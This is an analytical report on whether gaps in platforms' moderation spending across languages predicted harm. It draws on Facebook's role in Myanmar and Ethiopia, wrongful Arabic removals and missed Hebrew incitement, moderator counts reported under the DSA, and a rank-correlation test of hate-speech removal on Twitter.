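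| November 2021 | Gunmen kill Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, after posts about him spread on Facebook |
| November 2022 | A truce ends the war |
| December 2022 | His son and others sue Meta in Kenya |

Facebook announced automatic detection in the two languages about 11 months into the war. That fits the employees' estimate that a classifier took a year to build once a country became a priority.

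Some of the reported failures had little to do with language. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to deleting hateful posts because deletions would have hurt a measure of user engagement. Ethiopian members of Meta's trusted partner programme, through which local groups report dangerous posts directly to the company, said it responded complacently. One recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". If these accounts are right, extra Amharic reviewers would have found more posts that the company would then have chosen to leave up.

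Meta says it has invested heavily in moderation and works with partners who have local knowledge to catch posts that break its rules.

### The lawsuits in Kenya

The killing of Meareg Amare is the best-documented case of a death that followed specific Facebook posts. He was a Tigrayan who taught at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. In October 2021 a post stated his ethnicity and accused him of links with the TPLF. It went viral, and commenters called him a snake. Some complained that such posts only warned him, and they urged readers to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

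His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. He filed the case in Kenya because moderators for the region worked in Nairobi for the contractor Sama. The other petitioners are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International who says he can't return to Ethiopia after false accusations on Facebook. They allege that Facebook's recommendations amplified violent posts. According to Kenyans.co.ke, they also accuse Meta of taking too little care in training its algorithms to identify dangerous posts and in hiring staff. They seek a restitution fund, which allAfrica's *Kenya* puts at $2.4 billion and Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* puts at 1.6 billion.

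After four years of argument, the court has not yet ruled on whether thin moderation contributed to a death. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company that isn't registered there and that its terms of service sent disputes to the United States. In April 2025 the High Court rejected these arguments and referred the case to the Chief Justice, who appoints the panel of judges. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025) reports that Meta then asked for permission to appeal. The next hearing, on whether the petitioners could add new evidence, was set for 12 November 2026.

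Two other Kenyan lawsuits concern the moderators. Daniel Motaung, who had worked for Sama, sued in May 2022 over pay, mental health support and union busting. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal when Meta closed the Nairobi hub. The court was due to rule on both cases in February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. If the allegations are true, a count of moderators overstates the protection they provide, because exhausted and poorly supported staff make worse decisions.

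### Advertisements that called for killing

Global Witness tested Facebook's protection by submitting advertisements that plainly broke its rules. In each country, researchers wrote advertisements containing hate speech or threats and scheduled them for a future date. After Facebook approved or rejected the advertisements, the researchers deleted them before anyone could see them. The results don't depend on Facebook's own counts, so they avoid detection bias.

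| Country | Results published | Language | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | March 2022 | Burmese | 8 | 8 |
| Ethiopia | June 2022 | Amharic | 12 | 12 |
| Kenya | July 2022 | English and Swahili | 20 | 20 |
| United States | December 2022 | English | 10 | 9 |
| United States | December 2022 | Spanish | 10 | 6 |

The Burmese advertisements called for violence against the Rohingya, and the Amharic ones called for killing people from three of Ethiopia's main ethnic groups, the Amhara, the Oromo and the Tigrayans. Global Witness told Meta about the Ethiopian result, and Meta agreed that it should not have approved the advertisements. Global Witness then submitted two more in Amharic, and Facebook approved both. In Kenya, Facebook at first rejected some of the English versions under its policy on grammar and profanity but approved them after small corrections. The American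 advertisements contained death threats against election workers.

The other rows weaken the strong support that the first two seem to give the prediction. Facebook had spent the most on English, but its reviewers or software still missed nine of ten death threats in that language. They did better in Spanish.

The samples are also too small to show that Facebook screened advertisements less well in Burmese than in English. If Facebook approved 70% of such advertisements in Burmese, there would still be about a 6% chance of all eight getting through. Meta likewise called the American sample small and unrepresentative of what people see. But TikTok and YouTube rejected all 20 of the American advertisements, so stopping them was possible. Low detection rates in every language point to a weakness in how Facebook screened advertisements, which hiring Burmese or Amharic speakers would only partly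 fix.

The tests cover advertisements, not ordinary posts, which go through a different process. They also came after the violence in Myanmar and late in the Ethiopian war, so they couldn't have been used to predict either.

### From posts to killings

There is good evidence that hateful content spread widely in Myanmar. According to Human Rights Myanmar, UN investigators reviewed 43 Facebook pages and about 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017 and concluded that coordinated campaigns were part of a strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya. But nobody outside Facebook knows what share of users' feeds this material made up, and Facebook was unable to provide the country-level data on hate speech that the UN mission requested. The public evidence for Ethiopia consists mostly of individual posts. Experts told the Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that reviews the company's moderation decisions,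 that Ethiopians relied on Facebook for news of the war because the country's media hardly covered the affected areas.

It is harder to establish whether the content contributed to killings, and official findings are more cautious than many accounts of them. In March 2018 the mission's chair said social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, Time reported. In its report that September, the mission called social media's role significant and Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said the extent to which posts had led to real-world violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined".

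BSR found that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". It warned against overestimating Facebook's link to human rights violations. Facebook paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not audit how well the company enforced its rules. A critic in Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) complained that the assessment sidestepped the difficult questions the UN mission had raised.

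Amnesty International made a stronger case against Meta in its 2022 report on the Rohingya. It argued that the posts directly harmed the Rohingya's rights to equality and non-discrimination, whatever happened offline, and that the volume of posts created a significant risk of violence. In its 2023 report on northern Ethiopia, Amnesty called on Meta to compensate victims there. A finding of increased risk is easier to defend than a claim that particular posts caused particular deaths, but it doesn't show how many deaths Facebook would have prevented by employing more reviewers.

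Facebook posts may have caused little of the worst violence in Myanmar. The UN mission concluded that the army had planned its operations. In August 2017, the army flew in two infantry divisions and armed local Rakhine men before Rohingya militants attacked the police posts, which became its justification. The soldiers were under orders and didn't need Facebook to identify their targets. Facebook posts could still have made recruits more willing, encouraged the civilians who joined in, or persuaded the public to accept what the army did. The mission blamed Myanmar's authorities, including the army, for fostering a climate that legitimised human rights violations and let hate speech thrive.

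Posts probably mattered more where civilians acted on a rumour within days. In Mandalay in 2014, a false story that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and riots followed in which two people died. A reviewer who could read Burmese might have slowed that rumour. Moderators might also have helped Meareg Amare, because the posts singled him out three weeks before his death. Faster moderation could most plausibly have helped in cases like these, but they account for far fewer deaths than the army's campaign.

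According to the leaked estimates, Facebook removed so little hate speech anywhere that raising the removal rate for Burmese to the company-wide average would have achieved little by itself. Myanmar needed much better protection than Facebook gave anyone, or early bans on the accounts with the largest audiences.

### Would conflict alone have predicted both?

A forecaster who looked only at recent violence, and not at Facebook, would have picked out both countries. Myanmar's government had already driven out large numbers of Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s. Attacks in 2012 displaced more than 140,000 people, and in late 2016 the army carried out smaller operations using the same methods as its 2017 campaign. In 2018, two years before the Tigray war, the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre counted about 2.9 million new displacements from conflict and violence in Ethiopia, more than in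 any other country.

The theory that thin moderation explains the violence is especially hard to reconcile with the 2012 attacks, which killed at least 192 people when barely 1% of Myanmar's population was online. The organisers spread their campaign through publications, rallies and public statements. Exposure to hate speech on Facebook grew enormously over the next five years, but the risk of violence already existed.

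Thin safety coverage looks much less dangerous in places without a recent history of mass violence. In 2019 Facebook supported 111 languages but had translated its rules into only 41, and most of the countries where people speak the other 70 had no mass killing. Facebook failed the advertisement test as completely in Kenya as in Myanmar and Ethiopia, but Kenya's election the following month brought nothing like the violence of 2007 and 2008, which killed more than 1,000 people. Facebook also had no hate speech classifier for Assam's main language, and Assam saw no violence on the scale of either war.

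Conflict is therefore the better predictor of where mass violence will break out. The gap in safety spending helps with the narrower question of where people will be able to use a platform to spread hatred during a conflict without the company noticing. Madden and the activists correctly predicted this for Facebook in Myanmar, based on the combination of a history of attacks on Muslims, a population that got its news from one site, and a company that could hardly read the language.

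All three conditions may soon matter in Ethiopia again. According to Gathimba, the truce in Tigray had collapsed by November 2026. A forecast would have to start from the current number of reviewers who read Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, before anyone knows how the fighting will develop.

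## Wrongful removals in Arabic and missed incitement in Hebrew

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, Facebook's critics mainly objected to dangerous posts that stayed online. Many Arabic speakers complained instead that Facebook deleted their news footage and political comments as terrorist content. Facebook had both classifiers and reviewers for Arabic, its third most common language, but they often worked badly, which led to wrongful removals.

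### Two kinds of error

A classifier can miss a harmful post or flag a harmless one. The company chooses a cut-off score and removes posts that score above it. Raising the cut-off reduces wrongful removals but leaves up more harmful posts. The table gives invented figures for 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them harmful. Without a classifier, the company acts only on reports from users.

| | No classifier | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
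|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 50 | 400 | 800 |
| Harmful posts left up | 950 | 600 | 200 |
| Harmless posts removed | 10 | 200 | 2,680 |
| Harmless posts left up | 98,990 | 98,800 | 96,320 |

Lowering the cut-off removes another 400 harmful posts and another 2,480 harmless ones, or about six wrongful removals for each extra harmful post. That may be an acceptable trade-off for stopping calls to murder, but it is a poor one for stopping mild insults, especially if the harmless posts are reports from a war.

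Skilled reviewers can improve the trade-off. Suppose people check the 3,480 posts flagged at the low cut-off before the company removes any. If they wrongly confirm one harmless post in ten, the company wrongly removes 268 posts. If they don't understand the dialect and wrongly confirm half of the harmless posts, it wrongly removes 1,340.

### Arabic posts mistaken for terrorism

The best-known figure on Arabic comes from a document in the Facebook Papers. According to an Associated Press report in Arab News (2021), reviewers flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. The report doesn't give the number of posts Facebook checked or explain how it chose them.

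The wording could also mean either that reviewers flagged 77% of the harmless posts they saw or that 77% of the posts they flagged were harmless. The two rates can differ greatly. At the low cut-off in the table, 77% of removals are wrongful (2,680 of 3,480), but the company removes only 2.7% of all harmless posts. Neither reading means that Facebook deleted 77% of everything people wrote in Arabic.

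Facebook also found that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were wrong. People who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, so this rate doesn't apply to all removals. If users appeal 100 of 1,000 removals and win 50 times, anywhere from 5% to 95% of the 1,000 removals could be wrong, because nobody has checked the other 900.

The documents are more informative about the cause. Arabic has about 30 dialects, and speakers of some can't understand others. Facebook's contractors didn't sponsor work visas for their Arabic teams, so they hired locally, and most of the reviewers were Moroccan. The Casablanca office claimed in a survey that it could handle "every dialect". Reviewers made the wrong decision on 90% of one set of posts in Egyptian dialect. Contractors in Ireland told Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook employee, that they relied on Google Translate because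 the company didn't match posts to the languages they knew.

Reviewers who know a dialect poorly can both remove legitimate posts and miss harmful ones. Users in Iraq reported more hate speech than those anywhere else in the region, but one document described reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi dialect as "close to non-existent". A press freedom activist in Baghdad complained that Facebook banned journalists but failed to limit the influence of militias.

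Facebook's rules caused some of the removals, and even a reviewer fluent in Palestinian Arabic would have had to apply them. The company bans praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which includes Hamas and Hezbollah. Mai el-Mahdy, who worked on Arabic moderation until 2017, said that Facebook treated users as supporters of militants if they posted about militant activity without clearly condemning it.

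Wrongful removals also did damage. A former reporter in Aleppo said that Facebook had erased most of his documentation of Syrian government shelling because it was too graphic. Palestinian users learned to avoid the usual words for "martyr" and "prisoner". Others wrote in an old form of Arabic script without the dots that distinguish many letters, which Facebook's software read poorly. According to the internal documents, this script also got past Instagram's hate speech filters, so a technique that protects ordinary speech from wrongful removal can also hide incitement.

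### May 2021 in two languages

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into an 11-day war between Israel and Hamas, which governed Gaza. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) quotes a news account reporting that Israeli bombing killed 254 Palestinians and that 12 people died in Israel.

During the crisis, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. The Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem is one of Islam's holiest sites, and Israeli police had entered it days earlier. Facebook apologised and said its algorithms had confused the mosque with an armed group, the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade. BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar, later found that an employee of an outsourcing company had added the hashtag to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the armed group.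 A more accurate classifier would not have prevented this, but a check by someone who knew the region probably would have. Sissons (2022) wrote in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact in Israel* that expert teams at Meta now have to approve such keywords.

The Oversight Board asked for an independent investigation into whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and Meta hired BSR to carry it out. Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the company's decisions, examined internal data and reviewed individual cases. It published its findings in September 2022.

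| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for hostile speech in May 2021 | Yes | No |
| Reviewers | May not have known the dialect of the posts they received | Fluent, but some had left in the preceding weeks |
| Main error | Wrongful removals | Harmful posts left up |
| Also found | Incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas left up | Posts wrongly removed and accounts wrongly restricted |

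Meta's software found a much higher share of potential violations in Arabic than in Hebrew before anyone reported them. BSR attributed much of the difference to the Arabic classifier and to the rules on terrorist groups. The classifier was probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects, partly because that dialect is less common. If reviewers had misread Palestinian posts, the classifier would also have learned their mistakes and repeated them on far more posts than the reviewers saw.

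Reviewers of Hebrew posts were likely to understand both the words and their context, because most Hebrew speakers live in Israel and the language is more standardised than Arabic. But Meta had too few of these reviewers and no Hebrew classifier to search for posts that users had not reported. On peak days cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta was short of reviewers in both languages.

Wrongful removals also had lasting effects. Each removal could add a "strike" to the user's account, and enough strikes made the account harder to find or pushed its posts lower in other people's feeds. The strikes stayed unless the user appealed and won. Meta punished praise of a banned group more severely than incitement to violence or hate speech. A journalist whose posts Meta had mistaken for support of Hamas could therefore lose readers for later reports that broke no rule.

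BSR adjusted wrongful removals for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but nobody had data on how much rule-breaking content each group posted in Israel and the Palestinian territories. BSR could therefore show that both errors happened and which seemed more common in each language, but not their true rates. It also noted that missed posts are harder to measure than wrongful removals, because they leave no record like the complaints users can make when their posts are removed.

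Meta's rules, as well as its spending, affected the two languages differently. Hamas was both a government and a banned organisation, and Meta's policy made no exception for praising what it did as a government. Palestinians could therefore break the rules by discussing their own politics in a way that Israelis could not. BSR also pointed out that US terrorism lists, which Meta's list draws on, focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim, an imbalance that more Arabic reviewers would not have removed.

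BSR found no intentional bias, either across Meta or among individual employees, but identified several cases of unintentional bias, in which neutral-looking policies affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers more. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the assessment but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR relied on interviews and data from Meta, so its finding can't rule out hidden motives. Intent matters less for a forecast than for blame, since a language gap can cause the same errors whether or not anyone intends them.

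Magdy and colleagues checked Arabic removals without using Meta's data. They collected 448 deleted posts from users, most of them about the conflict, and asked ten Arab annotators to judge each one. In about 60% of their judgments, the annotators said the post broke none of Facebook's rules, and in 71% they said it should have stayed up. So in at least a tenth, they thought the post broke the rules but should have stayed up anyway, which is an objection to the rules rather than to how Facebook applied them. Users chose which posts to submit, so the 60% is not an estimate of Facebook's error rate in Arabic.

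Better moderation of Facebook and Instagram would also not have stopped some of the incitement. People BSR interviewed reported that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis. Only the sender and recipients can read WhatsApp's encrypted messages, so a Hebrew classifier on Facebook or Instagram could not have detected them.

### The Hebrew classifier after 2021

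BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 10 in full and 4 in part, promised to study whether 6 were feasible, and declined 1. By September 2022 it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, and a year later Meta (2023) marked the classifier recommendation as complete.

Hamas attacked Israel the following month, on 7 October, and another war began. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta then admitted internally that it was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Meta could therefore truthfully report that it had the classifier, even though it was not using it on a large part of Instagram.

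Meta also made its automatic filters stricter in response to hostile comments. When the comments continued, especially from the Palestinian territories, it tightened the filters again only there, according to The Wall Street Journal (2023). This is like moving from the high to the low cut-off in the table for one population. Meta's tools already performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic, so the change would have hidden more harmless comments along with the hostile ones.

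Meta made some decisions without any human review. Quartz reported that the Oversight Board examined a case in which Meta relied only on a classifier's score, both to remove a post and to reject the user's appeal. An appeal can't correct the classifier's errors if the same kind of score decides both the removal and the appeal.

Meta added protection in both languages. It increased its moderation resources for Hebrew after the attack, and in January 2024 it narrowed its ban on "praise" of dangerous groups to "glorification", according to Meta (2024). In November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. The leaked documents show that staff had identified the problem before the May 2021 war, three and a half years earlier. Meta expected the system to reduce errors but published no error rates from before and after the change.

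Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. It had already done four of these by September 2022, and its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. Meta dropped a plan to track hate speech by target, citing limited resources. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the Hebrew classifier reduced attacks on Arabs, or whether antisemitic posts became more or less common.

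Meta also seems to have kept evaluating its Arabic and Hebrew moderation unequally. An anonymous employee claimed that Meta did not check accuracy in Hebrew with the same processes as in Arabic, according to L'Orient Today's *The Guardian* (2024). Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported. In an October 2024 letter published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve civil society groups were still complaining that Meta removed too much Palestine-related content and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. But nobody has measured both errors in comparable samples from before and after Meta's changes.

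### The same two errors in four other languages

Arabic and Hebrew differ in politics as well as in moderation quality, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, spent 18 months studying content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) draws on interviews with users, activists, moderators and company representatives. It also uses a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, conducted from April 2024 to March 2025.

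| Language | Had content removed or restricted | Concerned about hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 58% | 82% |
| Quechua | 42% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 22% | 76% |

Concern about hate speech is similar in all four languages, but reported removals vary widely. All four languages have a shortage of data, so that shortage can't explain the difference. Political pressure may explain part of it. Elswah and colleagues suggest that Tamil speakers suspect censorship partly because governments where they live have gained more legal power to request removals.

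The survey measures users' experiences and opinions, not whether the removals were correct. Some of the removed posts surely broke the rules, and Kiswahili speakers often gave that as the reason. The percentages imply that each language had between 111 and 161 respondents. That is enough to show a difference between the Tamil and Kiswahili speakers surveyed, but frequent users who answer an online survey may not resemble other speakers.

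The interviews give a better idea of how the errors happen. Quechua moderators applied rules that had been translated from English into Spanish. They left up some harmful posts because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so matched no rule. Some users wrote in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had noticed that Quechua posts often went unmoderated. The 42% who reported removals may therefore include many people whose Spanish posts were removed.

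Some moderators reviewing Tamil posts saw only a machine translation into English and didn't know the original language. Users said platforms left up caste-based harassment because rules written in the United States didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. A classifier trained on decisions made under such rules would miss the same harassment, even if the company paid for plenty of labelled examples.

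Moderators in North Africa and East Africa faced the same mismatch that the Facebook Papers describe in Casablanca. A Tunisian might review posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans reviewed most Tanzanian posts. Moderators said they had to handle 700 to 1,000 cases a day. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, that leaves 29 to 41 seconds per case, which is little time to work out an unfamiliar expression.

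JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead assigns moderators to posts from their own country and relies less on software. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied. But the platform has only about three million users, and no one knows whether Facebook could afford the same approach.

### Predicting the type of error

A forecast that low company spending on a language will lead to "more harm" is too vague to test. Arabic and Hebrew both had weak protection in May 2021, but the failures were wrongful removals in Arabic and missed incitement in Hebrew, so a forecast of the same failure in both would have been wrong about one of them. A testable forecast has to specify whether the company will miss harmful posts, remove harmless ones, or both.

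The details of the spending gap help predict which kind of harm will appear. Where there is no classifier and few reviewers, as in Burmese in 2015, most harmful posts will stay up and wrongful removals will be relatively rare. With good reviewers but no classifier, as in Hebrew, the danger is greatest during a crisis, when posts multiply faster than a company can hire reviewers. A classifier without reviewers who know the dialect, as in Palestinian Arabic, can remove many harmless posts and still miss incitement. Adding that classifier can make a population worse off, particularly if the removed posts include warnings or evidence of abuses.

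BSR's report, published in September 2022, found that Meta's Arabic system was prone to wrongful removals and that its Hebrew system had missed incitement. A reader could have predicted the same pattern in the next war, and the reports from October 2023 fit that prediction. Those reports come mainly from leaks, employees and campaigners, so the match is suggestive but can't be scored like a measured outcome.

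A forecaster using the simple rule that harm follows conflict would have expected trouble in both languages. Meta's list of banned groups was a further reason to expect wrongful removals in Arabic. Neither the rule nor the list gave any sign that Hebrew incitement was likely to escape detection, so information about the company's tools and staff improved the forecast here, but only if it was accurate. A forecaster who trusted Meta's September 2023 update would have assumed that the Hebrew gap had closed a month before the war.

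## Moderator numbers and hate speech on Twitter

The cases so far began with places where something had already gone wrong, and many of the figures came from leaks. Twitter allows a fairer test. The DSA requires the company to publish how many moderators it has for its main languages, and outside researchers have measured how much hate speech stayed up in eight languages. The researchers chose these languages because they were widely used and had earlier research data, not because of known violence. Both numbers are available for six of the eight.

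### What platforms report about their moderators

Article 42 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content for their EU service in each of the EU's 24 official languages, and to describe the moderators' qualifications and training. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) compared the first reports from six companies and found that they counted moderators differently. Google, Meta and TikTok covered all 24 languages. LinkedIn gave figures for eleven and left out English. Snapchat published a list headed "language support" without explaining what the people on it did.

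X reported a global team of 2,294 people. Fortune (2023) compared this with 16,974 moderators at YouTube and 6,125 at TikTok as if all three were EU teams, which overstates the size of X's team relative to the other two. YouTube's total may be too high, since Google warned that adding up its figures for each language could count the same person more than once.

X's team then shrank quickly. The 2023 figures below come from X's first report (2023), as reproduced in Fortune, Daily Dot and Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). The other figures come from X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) and the report that followed it.

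| | Aug–Oct 2023 | Oct 2023–Mar 2024 | Apr–Sep 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team | 2,294 | 1,726 | 1,275 |
| English | 2,294 | 1,535 | 1,117 |
| German | 81 | 59 | 69 |
| French | 52 | 52 | 67 |
| Portuguese | 41 | 16 | 5 |
| Spanish | 20 | 29 | 15 |
| Arabic | 12 | 27 | Not listed |

Part of the fall in the number of English-speaking moderators comes from a change in how X counted them. In 2023 X listed every moderator as an English speaker, and in 2024 it assigned each person to one primary language. The small counts for some languages also depend on this method. In the last report, only 5 people had Portuguese as their primary language, but 22 could use it as a secondary one.

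X had almost no moderators for some languages with millions of users. In early 2024 it had one Polish-language moderator for about 11.7 million monthly users in Poland, and no Dutch-language moderators for 7.8 million in the Netherlands. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, reviewed reports from 2024 and 2025 and found that YouTube had 53 moderators for Dutch.

### Moderators relative to the number of tweets

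Moderator counts mean little without the amount of content to be moderated, so in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), Tonneau and several co-authors divided the number of moderators for each language by the volume of content in that language. They averaged each platform's moderator counts over the reports from 2023 and 2024 and treated EU languages that a platform left out as having no moderators. They estimated content volume from all the tweets posted on a single day for Twitter and from a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. They used software to identify the languages and corrected its errors using samples that native speakers had checked.

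The measure is simple:

relative staffing = (moderators ÷ content in the language) ÷ (moderators ÷ content in English)

The next table applies it to X's 2023 counts and to each language's share of original tweets, meaning tweets that are not reposts.

| Language | Moderators | Share of tweets | Moderators per 1% of tweets | Relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 0.7% | 116 | 139% |
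| English | 2,294 | 27.6% | 83 | 100% |
| French | 52 | 1.6% | 33 | 39% |
| Portuguese | 41 | 5.4% | 7.6 | 9% |
| Spanish | 20 | 6.7% | 3.0 | 4% |
| Arabic | 12 | 6.6% | 1.8 | 2% |

The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports averages across several reports of 9% for Portuguese and 7% each for Spanish and Arabic. The published figures for Spanish and Arabic are higher partly because X listed more moderators for both in early 2024. German ranks above English in both sets of figures, and French ranks third among these six languages.

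Bulgarian was the only other language with a higher ratio than English, which shows how unreliable the ratio is for small languages. X had one or two moderators who spoke Bulgarian and about as many who spoke Italian, which had 78 times as many posts. Bulgarian has a high ratio because few people tweet in it, but one moderator can't cover nights, weekends and holidays.

About 16 million EU users of X, or 14%, had no moderator for their national language. The figure was 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat. Human moderators could still review some of these users' posts, because many of them also post in other languages. The languages without moderators at X made up only 31% of tweets, on average, in the countries where they are official.

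YouTube divided its moderators more evenly among languages than X did. Most EU languages had more moderators relative to content than English did, and Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of the English level, against 7.5% on X. YouTube's remaining gap may partly be an artefact, because people post in Spanish and Portuguese all over Latin America but the DSA count covers only staff who serve the EU. Meta and TikTok pointed out that they had moderators for these languages elsewhere. This wouldn't explain the gap on X, because its counts are global.

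English moderator staffing is also a low standard to compare other languages against. X had about 27 moderators for every million English posts a day. If each moderator checked 800 posts in a shift, together they would see about 2% of the posts.

Comparing platforms should now be easier. Since July 2025, an EU regulation has prescribed a common machine-readable template, and the first reports to use it appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Reporting periods previously depended on when the Commission designated each platform. The template has separate tables for moderators and for the accuracy of automated systems, both broken down by language, but *Disarranged Harmonization* found that many platforms left out the accuracy figures.

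A test of the spending gap most needs the volume of posts in each language and an estimate of how much harmful content stays up. The reports still give neither, though they do show how many people moderate a language such as Spanish. A separate EU database records platforms' reasons for their moderation decisions, but it lacks the language data needed to show what happened to Spanish posts. *Trading nuance for scale?*, which analysed 439 million of these records from eight platforms, lists this among the database's main limitations.

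### Hateful tweets after five months

The 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues measured hate speech on Twitter. It covers tweets from 21 September 2022, which the researchers looked up again in February 2023. For each language, they drew a random sample of 30,000 tweets and a second sample in which tweets with more likes, replies and reposts were more likely to be selected. Three people judged each tweet by Twitter's rules at the time. Under those rules, hate speech had to attack a protected group, such as people of one religion or ethnicity, so mere insults did not count.

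The eight random samples yielded 706 hateful tweets. Five months later, 144 of them (20.4%) were gone. The last column of the table shows the prevalence of hateful tweets multiplied by the share that stayed up.

| Language | Hateful tweets found | Per 10,000 tweets | Gone after five months | Left up per 10,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 60 | 19.9% | 48 |
| Turkish | 151 | 50 | 23.2% | 39 |
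| Spanish | 97 | 32 | 17.5% | 27 |
| Arabic | 76 | 25 | 22.4% | 20 |
| German | 74 | 25 | 16.2% | 21 |
| English | 58 | 19 | 25.9% | 14 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 12 | 24.3% | 9 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 11 | 9.4% | 10 |

Twitter probably removed fewer than 20.4% of the hateful tweets. The data show when Twitter suspended an account, but not whether the company or the author deleted an individual tweet. Suspensions account for 8.6% of the hateful tweets and deletions of either kind for 11.8%, so Twitter removed between 8.6% and 20.4%. The uncertainty is greater for Turkish, which has one of the higher totals at 23.2%, with suspensions making up only 4.6 points.

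The amount of hate left up depended far more on how much people posted than on what share was removed. Hateful tweets were almost six times as common in French as in Portuguese, while the share left up varied only from 74% in English to 91% in Portuguese. Although Portuguese had the lowest removal rate, the researchers estimate that someone reading 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one about every five days in Portuguese, compared with more than one a day in French.

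### The rank correlation

If spending gaps predict where hate speech stays up, languages with more moderators per tweet should have higher removal rates. Spearman's rank correlation tests this by comparing the languages' order on these two measures. It equals 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It suits these data because it doesn't use the exact staffing ratios, which are unreliable, but only the order of the languages.

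Indonesian and Turkish drop out, because X has never reported moderators for them. The other six have these ranks, with 1 for the most moderators per tweet and 1 for the highest removal rate:

| Language | Staffing rank | Removal rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| English | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Portuguese | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Spanish | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
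| Arabic | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 38. With n = 6 languages, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 38 ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 228 ÷ 210 ≈ −0.09

There is no visible relationship between moderator numbers and the removal of hate speech. German had the most moderators for its volume but ranked fifth of six languages for removal, while Arabic had the fewest and ranked second.

Other reasonable choices change the number but not the conclusion. X's counts from early 2024 give 0.26, and its counts from later that year give −0.09 again. Counting only tweets that disappeared through suspensions, which Twitter certainly imposed, gives 0.03. Ranking the languages by hateful tweets left up per 10,000, from fewest to most, gives −0.03.

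Pooling the tweets gives the same result. In German, English and French, which each had at least 39% of the English staffing level, 20% of the 313 hateful tweets disappeared. In Portuguese, Spanish and Arabic, which each had 9% or less, 18% of the 205 hateful tweets disappeared.

### How much six languages can show

This test could have detected only a very strong relationship, so a result near zero is not strong evidence against the prediction. With six languages, the correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

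The removal rates are also uncertain, because hateful tweets are so rare that a sample of 30,000 tweets contains only 32 in Portuguese and 181 in French. The Portuguese rate of 9.4% is 3 tweets out of 32, and the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 24%. For English, the range is 16% to 38%. If three more of the Portuguese tweets had disappeared, Portuguese would have ranked fourth instead of last. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that their comparisons between languages could reliably detect only differences of at least 18 to 26 percentage points. The largest gap among the six languages, between English and Portuguese, is 16.5 points.

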